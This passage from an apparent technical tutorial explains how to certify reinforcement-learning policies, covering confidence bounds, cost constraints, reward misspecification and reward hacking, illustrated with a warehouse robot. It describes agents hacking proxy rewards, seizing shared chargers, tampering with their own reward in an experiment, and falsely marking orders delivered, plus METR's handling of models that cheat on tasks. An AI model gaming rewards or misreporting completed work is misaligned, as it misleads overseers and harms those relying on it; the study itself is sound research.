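where X̄ is the sample average, V the sample variance and b the range of the returns. Suppose no injury occurs in the test and the returns have a standard deviation of 0.10. The term with the variance is then tiny. The last term contains the full range of 101, but it shrinks with n and not just with its square root. A margin of 0.039 takes about 23,500 shifts. That is over 400 times fewer than with Hoeffding's inequality, though still about eight times more than counting.

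In a test, penalizing injuries has no advantage over counting them, since a depot that can detect an injury well enough to subtract 100 points can also record it. The penalty may still be useful in training, where it steers learning toward behavior that avoids injuries.

A limit of one injury in 1,000 shifts may also be less reassuring than it sounds. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one injury in 1,000 shifts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Ten robots work 1,000 shifts in 100 days, and over a full year the chance of at least one injury rises to 97%. To keep the chance of any injury in 1,000 shifts to 5%, the depot needs a rate of about 1 in 19,500, and to show that rate by counting injuries, it needs about 58,000 shifts without one.

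### When every violation scores zero or less

A certified return does give some information about violations if the designers build the reward so that no violating episode can score well. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a task as a tree whose leaves are simple requirements, such as reaching a target or avoiding a hazard, and whose branches combine them in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. Every episode gets a robustness score, which is positive if the episode meets the specification and negative if it violates it. The size of the score is the margin by which the episode meets or violates the specification.

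During training, the agent earns reward whenever this score rises, and pays a penalty for each moment in which it breaks a safety requirement. Over an episode the gains and losses in the score add up to the final score minus the initial one. The return G therefore equals U − c, where U is the scaled final score minus the discounted safety penalties, and c depends only on the starting state. U is never above zero in an episode that violates the specification. If U* is the highest value that U can take, then

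Pr( specification met ) ≥ E[U] / U*

Episodes that meet the specification contribute at most U* each to the average, and the others contribute at most zero, so E[U] can't exceed U* times the share of episodes that meet it. This argument is Markov's inequality again, applied to the shortfall U* − U.

The result holds for every policy, regardless of how it was trained. It requires episodes of limited length and a positive, finite U*. To use it with a certificate on expected return, the tester also has to know U* and the average of c, since E[U] is the expected return plus that average. Overestimating U* only weakens the bound, but underestimating U* makes the bound invalid.

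The depot's share of orders filled on time doesn't meet the central condition, because a shift with an injury can score 1.00. Suppose the depot changes its score so that a shift scores zero unless the robot injures nobody and fills at least 150 orders on time. A certified expected return of 0.90 then implies that at least 90% of shifts meet both requirements. To guarantee 99.9%, the certified return would have to be 0.999.

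The bound can be very loose in the other direction. A careful robot that fills exactly 160 orders in every shift and never injures anyone averages 0.80, so the bound guarantees only that 80% of its shifts are injury-free, when in fact all of them are. A fast robot that fills all 200 orders but injures someone in a tenth of its shifts averages 0.90, so anyone choosing by expected return will pick the fast one. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out the same problem in environments that involve chance, where the policy with the highest return need not be the one most likely to meet the specification. They prove that maximizing return is enough to meet it with probability 1 if the environment is deterministic, the agent has finitely many actions, and almost every starting state allows an episode with positive U.

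A tester who has the record of each shift should again count the shifts that meet the specification. Each shift counts as 1 if it meets the specification and 0 if it violates it, and in both cases that value is at least U/U*. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also count in their experiments, where their policies met the specification in 85% and 64% of evaluation episodes on two tasks that combine reaching a goal with avoiding hazards.

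### Four ways to limit a cost

Most research on safe reinforcement learning keeps hazards out of the reward and gives each episode a separate cost, C, with a budget, d. For the depot, let the cost be the number of orders not filled on time, with a budget of 20 per shift. There are four common ways to apply the budget:

- Expected cost: E[C] ≤ d. The average shift has at most 20 late orders. This is the certificate of 0.90 in different units.
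- A chance constraint: Pr( C > d ) ≤ ε. At most a share ε of shifts, say 5%, have more than 20 late orders.
- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average cost of the worst share α of shifts, say the worst tenth, is at most 20.
- A limit on every episode: no shift ever has more than 20 late orders.

Four robots show how these limits come apart.

| Late orders per shift | Average | Shifts over 20 | Average of the worst tenth | Worst shift |
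|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in every shift | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 40 in half of shifts, otherwise 0 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 200 in 10% of shifts, otherwise 0 | 20 | 10% | 200 | 200 |
| 200 in 4% of shifts, otherwise 18 | 25.3 | 4% | 91 | 200 |

The first three robots meet the limit on expected cost equally well, but only the first meets the other limits. The last robot fails the limit on expected cost but satisfies a 5% chance constraint. A limit on the cost of every episode implies all the other limits. A CVaR limit on the worst tenth of episodes implies the limit on expected cost and a 10% chance constraint.

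A limit on expected cost can even favor the riskier of two options. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates this with two paths, where the path with the lower expected cost is also more likely to incur a very high cost. In the depot, one aisle might cause no late orders on 90% of days and 120 on the rest, while another always causes 15. The first aisle has the lower average, 12, but it exceeds the budget of 20 on one day in ten.

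Safety theorems often concern only the expected cost. The one in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability over the randomness of learning, that expected cost stays within the budget, and the paper warns that single episodes may exceed it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cost can be chosen so that limiting its expectation also limits a probability, but that this doesn't make the two kinds of limit equivalent. For example, the depot could count each second that the robot spends too close to a person and limit the expected total to 0.001 seconds per shift. If each incident lasts at least a second, incidents then occur in at most 1 shift in 1,000. But a robot with one 100-second incident in 10,000 shifts averages 0.01 seconds per shift and exceeds the limit, although its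 incidents are ten times rarer than required.

Whether to limit the frequency of overruns or their size depends on the kind of harm. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) recommends limiting average severity where harm grows with the size of the overrun, as it does for cumulative exposure to something harmful. A chance constraint, which limits frequency, suits events that are about equally bad each time, and a decision maker can easily choose what probability of an overrun to allow.

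A method with a lower average cost can still exceed its budget more often. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) compared two methods for controlling a simulated runner with a hidden speed limit. The first had the lower average cost but exceeded its budget in 15.8% of episodes, against 12.3% for the second. The first method's overruns were smaller, at about 13 units each against 20. In a second simulated task, with a four-legged robot, the first method exceeded its budget about half as often as the second but by twice as much, so the average overrun per episode was nearly equal.

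### A policy that met its average and broke its limit

In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2024) measured how often single episodes exceed a limit set on expected cost. A simulated robot had to reach goals without hitting obstacles, in three environments of increasing difficulty. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each step with a collision added one unit of cost. The limit was 15 units.

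PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method, increases the penalty for collisions during training until the average cost is within a set limit. The average settled around 15, which met the limit, but more than 30% of episodes exceeded it.

Li and colleagues then trained policies with a chance constraint, which they handle as a limit on a quantile of the cost. Requiring that at most 10% of episodes cost more than 15, for example, is the same as requiring the 90% quantile of the cost to be at most 15. With a target of 90%, their policies stayed within the budget in 89% to 90% of episodes, and with a target of 95%, in 93% to 95%. The stricter target lowered the return in all three environments, from 0.77 to −0.66 in the hardest one, where the obstacles move. These figures are also measured averages over trained policies, and several are a point or two below the target, so none of them is a certificate.

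The overruns can also be large. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested constrained policy optimization on a similar navigation task with a cost budget of 25. Its average cost was 19, but the worst ten of each 100 episodes averaged 139. The policies had also nearly stopped doing the task. Their return was 2.9, while three other methods had returns of about 25 and average costs of roughly twice the budget.

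In a version of the task with two hazards, one of their policies stayed within the budget in 94% of episodes, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 116. It would therefore pass a 10% chance constraint but fail a CVaR limit by a wide margin. This result comes from a single training run.

Stronger constraints didn't help on this kind of task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of constraints, and as the penalties grew, the return collapsed before the worst tenth came within the budget. But in simulated running tasks, several methods kept the worst tenth within the budget and still ran well. The difference seems to depend on whether the policy can produce safe episodes with a high return often enough, though Tetteh and Fleming caution that they only observed an association.

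### Certifying the stricter limits

A certificate on expected return also implies a weak lower bound on CVaR, the average return over the worst share α of shifts. If the mean is at least 0.90 and no shift can return more than 1, that average is at least 1 − 0.10/α. The bound is 0.80 for the worst half of shifts. For the worst tenth it is zero, which adds no information because returns were already known to be at least zero.

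Test data give a better limit, but a high one requires many shifts. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, set out several inequalities for calculating it, including one from Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019). That inequality replaces a small share of the best test shifts with shifts that have the worst possible score, then averages the worst tenth of the result. With 1,000 shifts and 95% confidence, the share is 3.9%. If all 1,000 shifts scored close to 0.94, the worst tenth consists of 3.9 percentage points at zero and 6.1 at 0.94, so its certified average is 0.58. With 10,000 shifts, it rises to 0.82. The same 1,000 shifts certify a mean of 0.90, because a few undetected bad shifts lower the average of all shifts much less than the average of the worst tenth.

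Chance constraints are easy to test on a finished policy by counting overruns, but they are harder to plan for. An expected cost depends only on how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, so planning for it with a known model is a linear problem. The probability of an overrun depends on the whole course of an episode. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, handle this by tracking the remaining budget along with the state. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from samples, then works backward from the end of the episode to compute, for each state and remaining budget, the highest probability of an overrun consistent with the samples. If this probability is below the allowed level, the policy meets the constraint with high probability.

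The confidence range describes the environment rather than any particular policy, so the same samples can certify many policies at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. The number of samples needed for the safety part grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the safety margin of the policies that the resulting policy is compared with. Halving the margin therefore requires four times as many samples, and Lu and Yi prove that no method of this kind can avoid this growth. Their result assumes finitely many states, only a few possible successors for each, and a simulator that can produce the next state from any state on request. It also assumes that someone can solve the planning problem, which may take too long in practice.

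No amount of testing can certify a limit on every episode. After a million shifts without an injury, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is still about 3 per million shifts. A limit that holds in every episode has to come from the way the system works. One approach, Sauté RL, adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. Tetteh and Fleming reported that it failed on their navigation task. Another approach is to check each action just before the robot carries it out. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a cost limit for each step from the remaining budget and the remaining time, and changes any action that would exceed it. In the depot, a device that cuts the motor whenever a person comes within a meter would work similarly. It can protect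 people in every shift if its sensors work and the robot can stop in time.

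## Checking that the reward measures what was wanted

The depot robot's score counts only the orders it fills on time, but the manager also wants the other machines to keep working. Researchers call a score like this a proxy for the intended reward, and they call the mismatch between them reward misspecification. A certificate on the proxy gives a bound on the intended reward only if the tester can also bound how far the two differ for this robot.

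Suppose the intended return of a shift is its share of orders on time, minus 0.50 if the robot took over the charging points. In a real depot nobody has this formula. If the engineers had it, they would have used it as the reward.

### Subtracting the error

Write V(π) for the expected return under the proxy and V*(π) for the expected return under the intended reward. If the two rewards differ by at most e in every episode, their averages also differ by at most e, so

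V*(π) ≥ V(π) − e

If the certified bound is 0.90 and e is 0.05, the intended return is at least 0.85. This holds for every policy, but a small e that covers every possible episode is hard to obtain. In the depot example, e would have to be 0.50. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases the proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

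Engineers are more likely to know an average error. They might ask people to judge a sample of the training shifts, compare the judgments with the proxy, and find a mean difference of 0.01. But the robot may produce a different mix of shifts from the one in the training data. If no kind of shift is more than C times as likely under the robot's policy as in the data, then

V*(π) ≥ V(π) − C·e

because each error counts at most C times as much in the robot's average as it did in the data. With an average error of 0.01 and a C of 50, the tester has to subtract 0.50, and the certified 0.90 shrinks to 0.40.

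This can happen. Suppose robots took over the chargers in 2% of the training shifts, and the proxy is wrong by 0.50 in those shifts and right in the others. Its average error is then 0.01. A robot that takes over the chargers every morning does so 50 times as often as robots did in the training shifts. If it then works slowly in the afternoon, it fills 90% of its orders on time, and its intended return is exactly 0.40.

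In *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show that a low training error in a learned reward doesn't guarantee low regret. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of the best achievable return, here as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. In the depot, the policy with the highest proxy return takes over the chargers and works at full speed. Its intended return is 0.50, while the best policy gets 0.95 and the worst 0.40, so its regret is 82%. If only 0.2% of the training shifts had contained a takeover, the average error would have been 0.001, and the regret would still be 82%.

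C is the largest importance weight, the same quantity that made it so expensive to score a new policy on an old policy's data. In the example with ten trips and two aisles, it was 110. An average error of 0.01 then costs up to 1.10, which leaves no bound at all. A second formula is often tighter:

V*(π) ≥ V(π) − √(average squared weight) × √(average squared error)

The average squared weight in the aisle example was about 22. If the root of the average squared error is 0.01, the tester only has to subtract 0.047. For the robot that always takes over the chargers, both formulas subtract 0.50. Neither gives a bound if the training data contain no takeovers. (A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, keeps C to at most 1/q by design.)

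The tester can get rid of C by measuring the error on the certified robot's own shifts. Suppose people work out the intended return of 100 randomly chosen test shifts, and it differs from the proxy by 0.01 on average. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.122, so the intended return is at least 0.901 − 0.132 = 0.77. The confidence is 90%, because each of the two bounds may fail 5% of the time. If people can judge all 1,000 shifts, the tester doesn't need the proxy and can certify the intended return directly. Both methods work only if the judges see what matters. Someone who watches the robot but not the machines that have run out of power will report an error of zero. A learned cost model used as a constraint needs the same check.

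### When a proxy can't be hacked

An incomplete proxy might still be harmless if a higher score under it never meant a lower intended return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

and otherwise they are unhackable. In one of their examples, a robot can clean three rooms that are equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

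The cleaning robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can instead choose between actions at random, with any probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The depot shows why. Suppose a takeover costs only 0.02. The robot has four fixed plans:

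| Plan | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Queue, work slowly | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Queue, full speed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Take over the chargers, work slowly | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Take over the chargers, full speed | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Both columns rank the four plans in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable for these plans. But if the robot can also vary its speed at random, it can take over the chargers and fill 95.1% of its orders on time. This beats queueing at full speed by 0.001 under the proxy but is worse by 0.019 under the intended reward. The same reversal is possible however small the intended reward's penalty for taking over the chargers is. In general, expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state (its occupancy measure). If two such sums use different weights, and the policy can be adjusted freely, some small adjustment will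 raise one sum and lower the other.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds for good policies alone, meaning all those whose expected return is within some ε of the maximum. The depot's maximum is 1.00, so with an ε of 0.10 these are exactly the policies for which a certificate of 0.90 is true. The theorem also covers an aspiration of 0.88 to 0.92, since it applies to any set in which one can change all the action probabilities slightly without leaving the set. It doesn't cover an aspiration of exactly 0.90, but only because all policies that meet it have the same proxy return. Their intended returns still range from 0.40 to 0.90 if a takeover lowers the intended return by 0.50.

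By contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that any finite list of policies with different occupancy measures has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward. A buyer choosing among four finished controllers is therefore in a better position than an engineer training one.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no learning algorithm would find that pair. They cite an experiment by other researchers in which agents trained on deliberately flawed proxies hacked those proxies in five of nine settings.

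### Proxies that correlate with the intended reward

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition that is closer to how people choose proxies. Designers usually have some ordinary behavior in mind and pick a reward that works for it. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses this definition for its guarantee, calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

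A very bad proxy can still correlate highly with the intended return. Suppose the correlation is computed over whole shifts, and the base policy takes over the chargers in 2% of them, lowering the intended return by 0.50 each time. If the proxy, the share of orders filled on time, has a standard deviation of 0.10 and doesn't depend on takeovers, its correlation with the intended return is 0.82. The base policy fills 94% of orders on time, so its intended return is 0.93, while a robot that maximizes the proxy gets 0.50. If the base policy never takes over the chargers, the correlation is 1, and the robot still gets 0.50.

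The remedy is to subtract from the proxy return a penalty that grows as the agent's occupancy measure moves away from the base policy's. The result is provably a lower bound on the improvement in true return. The better the proxy reward correlates with the true reward, the smaller the penalty can be. The penalty uses the χ² divergence, which equals the average squared weight minus 1 and so measures the same thing as the tighter formula above. In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar and a language model, training with the penalty raised the true return above the base policy's.

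Language model developers usually penalize changes in the agent's action probabilities instead. Laidlaw and colleagues found this penalty harder to tune in some environments. The depot robot makes hundreds of decisions per shift and needs to change only one to take over the chargers.

### How much the designer has to specify

A hacked proxy may do little damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when the damage becomes catastrophic. They consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes. For comparison they use two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants:

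- One also knows nothing about the environment and acts blindly. A robot like this falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The best value such an agent can achieve is V₀.
- The other knows the environment well and maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. It might rearrange the world completely, and the researchers expect its value to be close to zero.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between these two levels. Their main theorem gives the least amount of information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to stay above the threshold:

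information ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, v)

Here v is the average value of the agent with the unrelated reward, plus half a standard deviation. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. The quantity p measures how reliably a capable agent can bring about one particular outcome. For each outcome, the highest probability of reaching it is averaged over possible environments, and p is the largest of these averages.

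The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Any one good outcome the designer describes will probably turn out to be unreachable, so the designer needs a list of alternatives. The less likely each one is to be reachable, the longer the list must be.

With a V† of 0.50 and a v of 0.01, d is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. No one could write that by hand, but it's small next to the training data of a large language model. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers, with terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. With the same V†, d reaches a terabyte only if v is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. So the claim that the information can't be obtained depends on how close v is to zero,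 which nobody has measured.

The theorem makes two other assumptions. The first is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one flooded depot is bad reveals nothing about the next. The researchers relax this by grouping outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that the bound can stay just as large, at least if the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a group are equally reachable. The second is that the range of reachable outcomes is unrelated to what people want. In a depot built for filling orders, though, most outcomes within easy reach are fairly good. The assumption is more plausible for an agent so capable that it could bring about almost anything.

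### Limited optimization

The same paper has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They take an agent that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the blind policies)

where a larger λ means stronger optimization. They prove that, however little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that the best blind policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Such an agent is safe by their definition, since V₀ is at or above the threshold, and it is also more useful than no optimization.

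The depot example can illustrate this, with ordinary behavior as the starting point instead of a blind policy. The robot queues and works slowly in 49% of shifts, queues and works at full speed in another 49%, and takes over the chargers and works at full speed in the remaining 2%. A takeover again counts as a loss of 0.50.

| λ | Shifts with a takeover | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
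| 0 | 2% | 0.902 | 0.892 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.927 | 0.903 |
| 50 | 33% | 0.966 | 0.801 |
| 100 | 86% | 0.993 | 0.564 |
| No limit | 100% | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Mild optimization mostly makes the robot work faster, as the manager wanted, but strong optimization makes it take over the chargers. The proxy return increases with each row of the table, and a certificate of 0.90 would be true in every row. A tester who sees only the proxy return can't tell where the intended return starts to fall.

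The theorem proves that a good λ exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and the gain may be tiny. In the table, the intended return rises by only about 0.01.

### Whether a moderate target helps

An aspiration also seems to limit optimization, because the agent stops short of the maximum. But λ limits how far the robot's behavior moves away from ordinary behavior, while an aspiration limits only the score. Here are three ways to get an expected return of exactly 0.90:

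| Behavior | Shifts with a takeover | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Queue, full speed in half of the afternoons | 0% | 0.90 |
| Maximize in a third of shifts, minimize in the rest | 33% | 0.73 |
| Take over the chargers, work slowly | 100% | 0.40 |

The aspiration permits all three, so whether the agent chooses the first depends on its other criteria.

The theorems of Marklund and colleagues don't settle the matter. The lower bound on information applies to an agent that picks the policy with the highest proxy return, but an agent that aims for 0.90 doesn't. Goldilocks' Law applies to agents that stay near a harmless starting point, but an agent can meet an aspiration while far from that point. To use that result, a designer would have to supplement the aspiration with a limit on divergence from the starting point.

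### Comparing with no agent at all

The return also has to be compared with a baseline. If the depot's human staff filled 93% of orders on time before the robot came, a robot with an intended return of 0.90 makes things worse, even though 0.90 is close to the maximum of 1.

Later in 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, built a definition of catastrophe on this comparison. The baseline value is what the designer gets if nobody deploys an agent. Anything below it is detrimental, though not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase is also below the baseline. A second reference point supplies the scale. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description in a programming language, among those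 independent of the true reward. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

An η of 0 means the outcome is no better than it would be with no agent, and an η of 1 means the agent has undone everything that made the world better than a random arrangement.

One example is a small grid with one desirable and one undesirable spot, where people have already moved things close to the desirable one. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make. The orthogonal value is zero, so any performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

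Suppose the depot's baseline is 0.93 and a building arranged at random would fill no orders. The robot that takes over the chargers and works slowly has an intended return of 0.40, a loss of 0.53 out of 0.93. Its performance is therefore 0.57-catastrophic, even though its certificate of 0.90 is still true.

This definition replaces one that the researchers used in a first version of the other paper. The earlier definition relied on guesses about what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would do. The new definition still has an unresolved problem, because the shortest description depends on the programming language. The researchers argue that all common languages would give a similar answer, but they have no proof.

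The definition applies however an agent chooses its actions, so it covers agents with an aspiration. But it includes no theorem about which agents stay above the baseline. It also averages over the designer's uncertainty before the design work starts, so it evaluates a way of building agents, while a certificate covers one finished policy. A tester can still use the baseline, for example by measuring the depot's intended return for some weeks without a robot and requiring the robot's lower bound to exceed it.

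### A bounded reward that agents learned to satisfy directly

Some researchers hope to make rewards safer by capping them, because a cap limits how much an agent can gain by exploiting the reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a cap keeps a standard learning algorithm from tampering with its reward.

The agents had to solve small puzzles on a grid, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They earned reward for solving the puzzle and for reducing three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew slowly, and fell when the agent did the corresponding thing. The reward from the needs in each step was the drop in the sum of their squares. These drops can't add up to more than the starting sum, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so no behavior could earn more than 0.75 from the needs. Metoyer then gave some agents a tampering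 action that set all three needs to zero.

In the door puzzle, 71 of 80 training runs without the tampering action learned to solve the task, compared with 2 of 80 runs with it. In a second puzzle, the numbers were 20 of 20 without it and 0 of 20 with it.

The reward didn't favor this outcome. An agent that never solves the puzzle can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that the best solutions with tampering earned at least 1.46, using the tampering action once or twice before reaching the goal. The trained agents earned only about 0.70 and kept choosing almost at random among their seven actions. Metoyer suggests, but didn't test, that random behavior resets the needs often enough to collect most of the reward available without solving the puzzle, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little influence.

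Penalizing tampering solved the problem in the door puzzle. Under one training setup, 1 of 20 runs succeeded with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 each time, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted before the experiment that agents would keep tampering at 0.1. Of his 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, and he reports all of them. The results come from two simple puzzles and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings, so they show that a cap can fail to protect a reward, but not how often it will.

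For a certificate, it matters where the threshold lies. The failed agents typically collected 93% to 96% of the possible reward from their needs, so a certificate on that part of the reward would have looked excellent. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.65 on the total reward could also meet its goal by tampering alone. A threshold above 0.75 does better. An episode that solves the puzzle can add at most 1 to the 0.75, so

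Pr( puzzle solved ) ≥ V − 0.75

and a certified total of 1.25 implies that the agent solves at least half of its puzzles. The moderate threshold is the unsafe one here, because tampering earns less than honest work. In the depot it's the other way around: the takeover earns more than queueing, and no threshold on the proxy can exclude it.

### Deciding how to score cheating

When a tester notices that an agent got its score in an unintended way, the tester has to decide how to count that score. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, faces this choice when models cheat on its tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Counting a cheated task as completed can make this estimate longer than counting it as failed. A confidence interval calculated under one of these rules accounts only for sampling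 error, not for the choice of rule.

The choice of rule can decide whether a robot passes. Suppose the depot robot averages 0.94 over 1,000 test shifts, and the tester finds that in 100 of them it scored 1.00 by marking every order as delivered without delivering any.

| Rule for the 100 shifts | Average | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded score | 0.940 | 0.901 |
| Leave them out | 0.933 | 0.893 |
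| Score them as zero | 0.840 | 0.801 |

Only the first rule leads to a certificate of 0.90. Leaving the shifts out also means that the bound covers only shifts without false deliveries, which the depot can't order separately. Scoring the false deliveries as zero matches what the customers received. The tester should choose the rule before the test, when nobody knows which one the robot needs to pass. Even the strictest rule applies only to cheating that someone finds, so the depot also has to check a random sample of deliveries against what arrived.

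## Checking how the return was earned

Suppose the depot has checked its deliveries and found that every order scored as on time did arrive on time. The manager still doesn't know what the robot did to deliver them. The certificate doesn't show this, because expected return is a single number, and policies that behave differently can have the same expected return.

### Thirty dimensions and one equation

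Take a small discounted problem with 10 reachable states and 4 actions in each. A policy's occupancy measure then consists of 40 numbers x(s, a), one for each action a in each state s, with later visits counting for less. The numbers depend on one another, because a robot can act in a state only as often as it gets there. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = P₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

where P₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, γ is the discount factor, and the last sum runs over every state s′ and action a′ that might lead to s. There are ten such equations, which leaves 40 − 10 = 30 dimensions. Counting probabilities gives the same result. In each of the 10 states the policy can set the probabilities of three actions freely, and the fourth has to bring the total to 1.

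Expected return is a weighted sum of the same 40 numbers,

V(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. Requiring a particular value of V(π) adds one more equation and leaves 29 dimensions. A lower bound such as V(π) ≥ 0.90 leaves all 30, since an inequality cuts away part of the set of policies without flattening it. An aspiration of 0.88 to 0.92 leaves all 30 as well.

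Giving the agent a memory adds some further freedom, which the 40 numbers don't measure. Dima and colleagues use a known result that every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure, and hence the same expected total. But the two policies can still group the same actions into episodes differently.

Fixing a target for another metric usually removes one more dimension. If the depot fixed the averages of five metrics, the robot would typically have 25 dimensions left.

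At each step, the algorithm of Dima and colleagues picks one candidate action from all the available ones, by any procedure the designer likes. The designer can build a safety criterion into this procedure. The algorithm then adds a few other candidates that can correct the average, and gives the first candidate as much probability as the aspiration allows. The proof that the agent meets its aspiration holds for every such procedure, including one that always picks the action that takes over the charging points. A correct guarantee on the expected total is therefore not evidence that the designer included a safety criterion or that it worked.

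### Two robots that average 0.94

In the depot's two-step model, the robot can queue for the chargers or take them over in the morning, then work slowly or at full speed in the afternoon. We now also let it stand idle for the whole shift and fill no orders.

The first robot queues every morning and works at full speed in 90% of afternoons. Its expected return is 0.48 + 0.46 = 0.94. It does ordinary work, slightly slower than it could.

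In 94% of its shifts, the second robot takes over the charging points, works at full speed, and fills every order. It idles in the other 6%. Its expected return is 0.94 × 1.00 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.94.

If both robots average 0.94 in a test of 1,000 shifts, they get the same certificate, with a bound of 0.901. A tester who looked at the individual shifts would notice that the second robot scored zero on about 60 of them. Its returns have a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the first.

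The spread doesn't always reveal a takeover, though. A third robot takes over the chargers every morning and then works at full speed on 40% of afternoons. It also averages 0.94, and its standard deviation is 0.049, almost the same as that of the robot that queues. A fourth could take over the chargers and then wait for as long as the queue would have lasted. Every one of its shifts would return exactly what queueing would have returned, so no analysis of the returns could distinguish it from one that queues.

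The four robots differ in how often they take over the chargers, which they do in 0%, 94%, 100% and 100% of their shifts. Like expected return, this share is an average over what the policy does, but it counts takeovers, which the reward gives a weight of zero.

### Targets near the highest or lowest return

The argument has an exception when the target is close to the best or worst achievable return. Few policies can meet such a target, so the bound does limit how the agent can earn the return. The table shows the possible shares of shifts with a takeover at a given expected return, in the two-step model without idling.

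| Expected return | Fewest takeovers | Most takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.86 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.96 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 100% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

An expected return between 0.90 and 0.95 puts no limit on how often the robot takes over the chargers. Above 0.95, the return implies a minimum rate of takeovers rather than a maximum. A robot with a certified expected return of 0.99 must be taking over the chargers in at least 80% of its shifts, so a buyer who took the higher number as a sign of a better robot would be choosing one that usually does this.

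At the lower end the restriction helps, because a robot that averages 0.85 can only be queueing and working slowly. That protection disappears if the robot can also idle, since it could then take over the chargers in 86% of shifts, idle in the rest, and average 0.86. Idling doesn't loosen the rows for 0.96 to 1.00, because it only lowers the average.

In the problem with 30 dimensions, the set of occupancy measures with a given expected return shrinks very quickly as that return approaches the maximum. If a single policy achieves the maximum, the set's volume near it is proportional to the 29th power of the gap between the return and the maximum. Halving the gap makes the set about 540 million times smaller.

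### Measuring side effects

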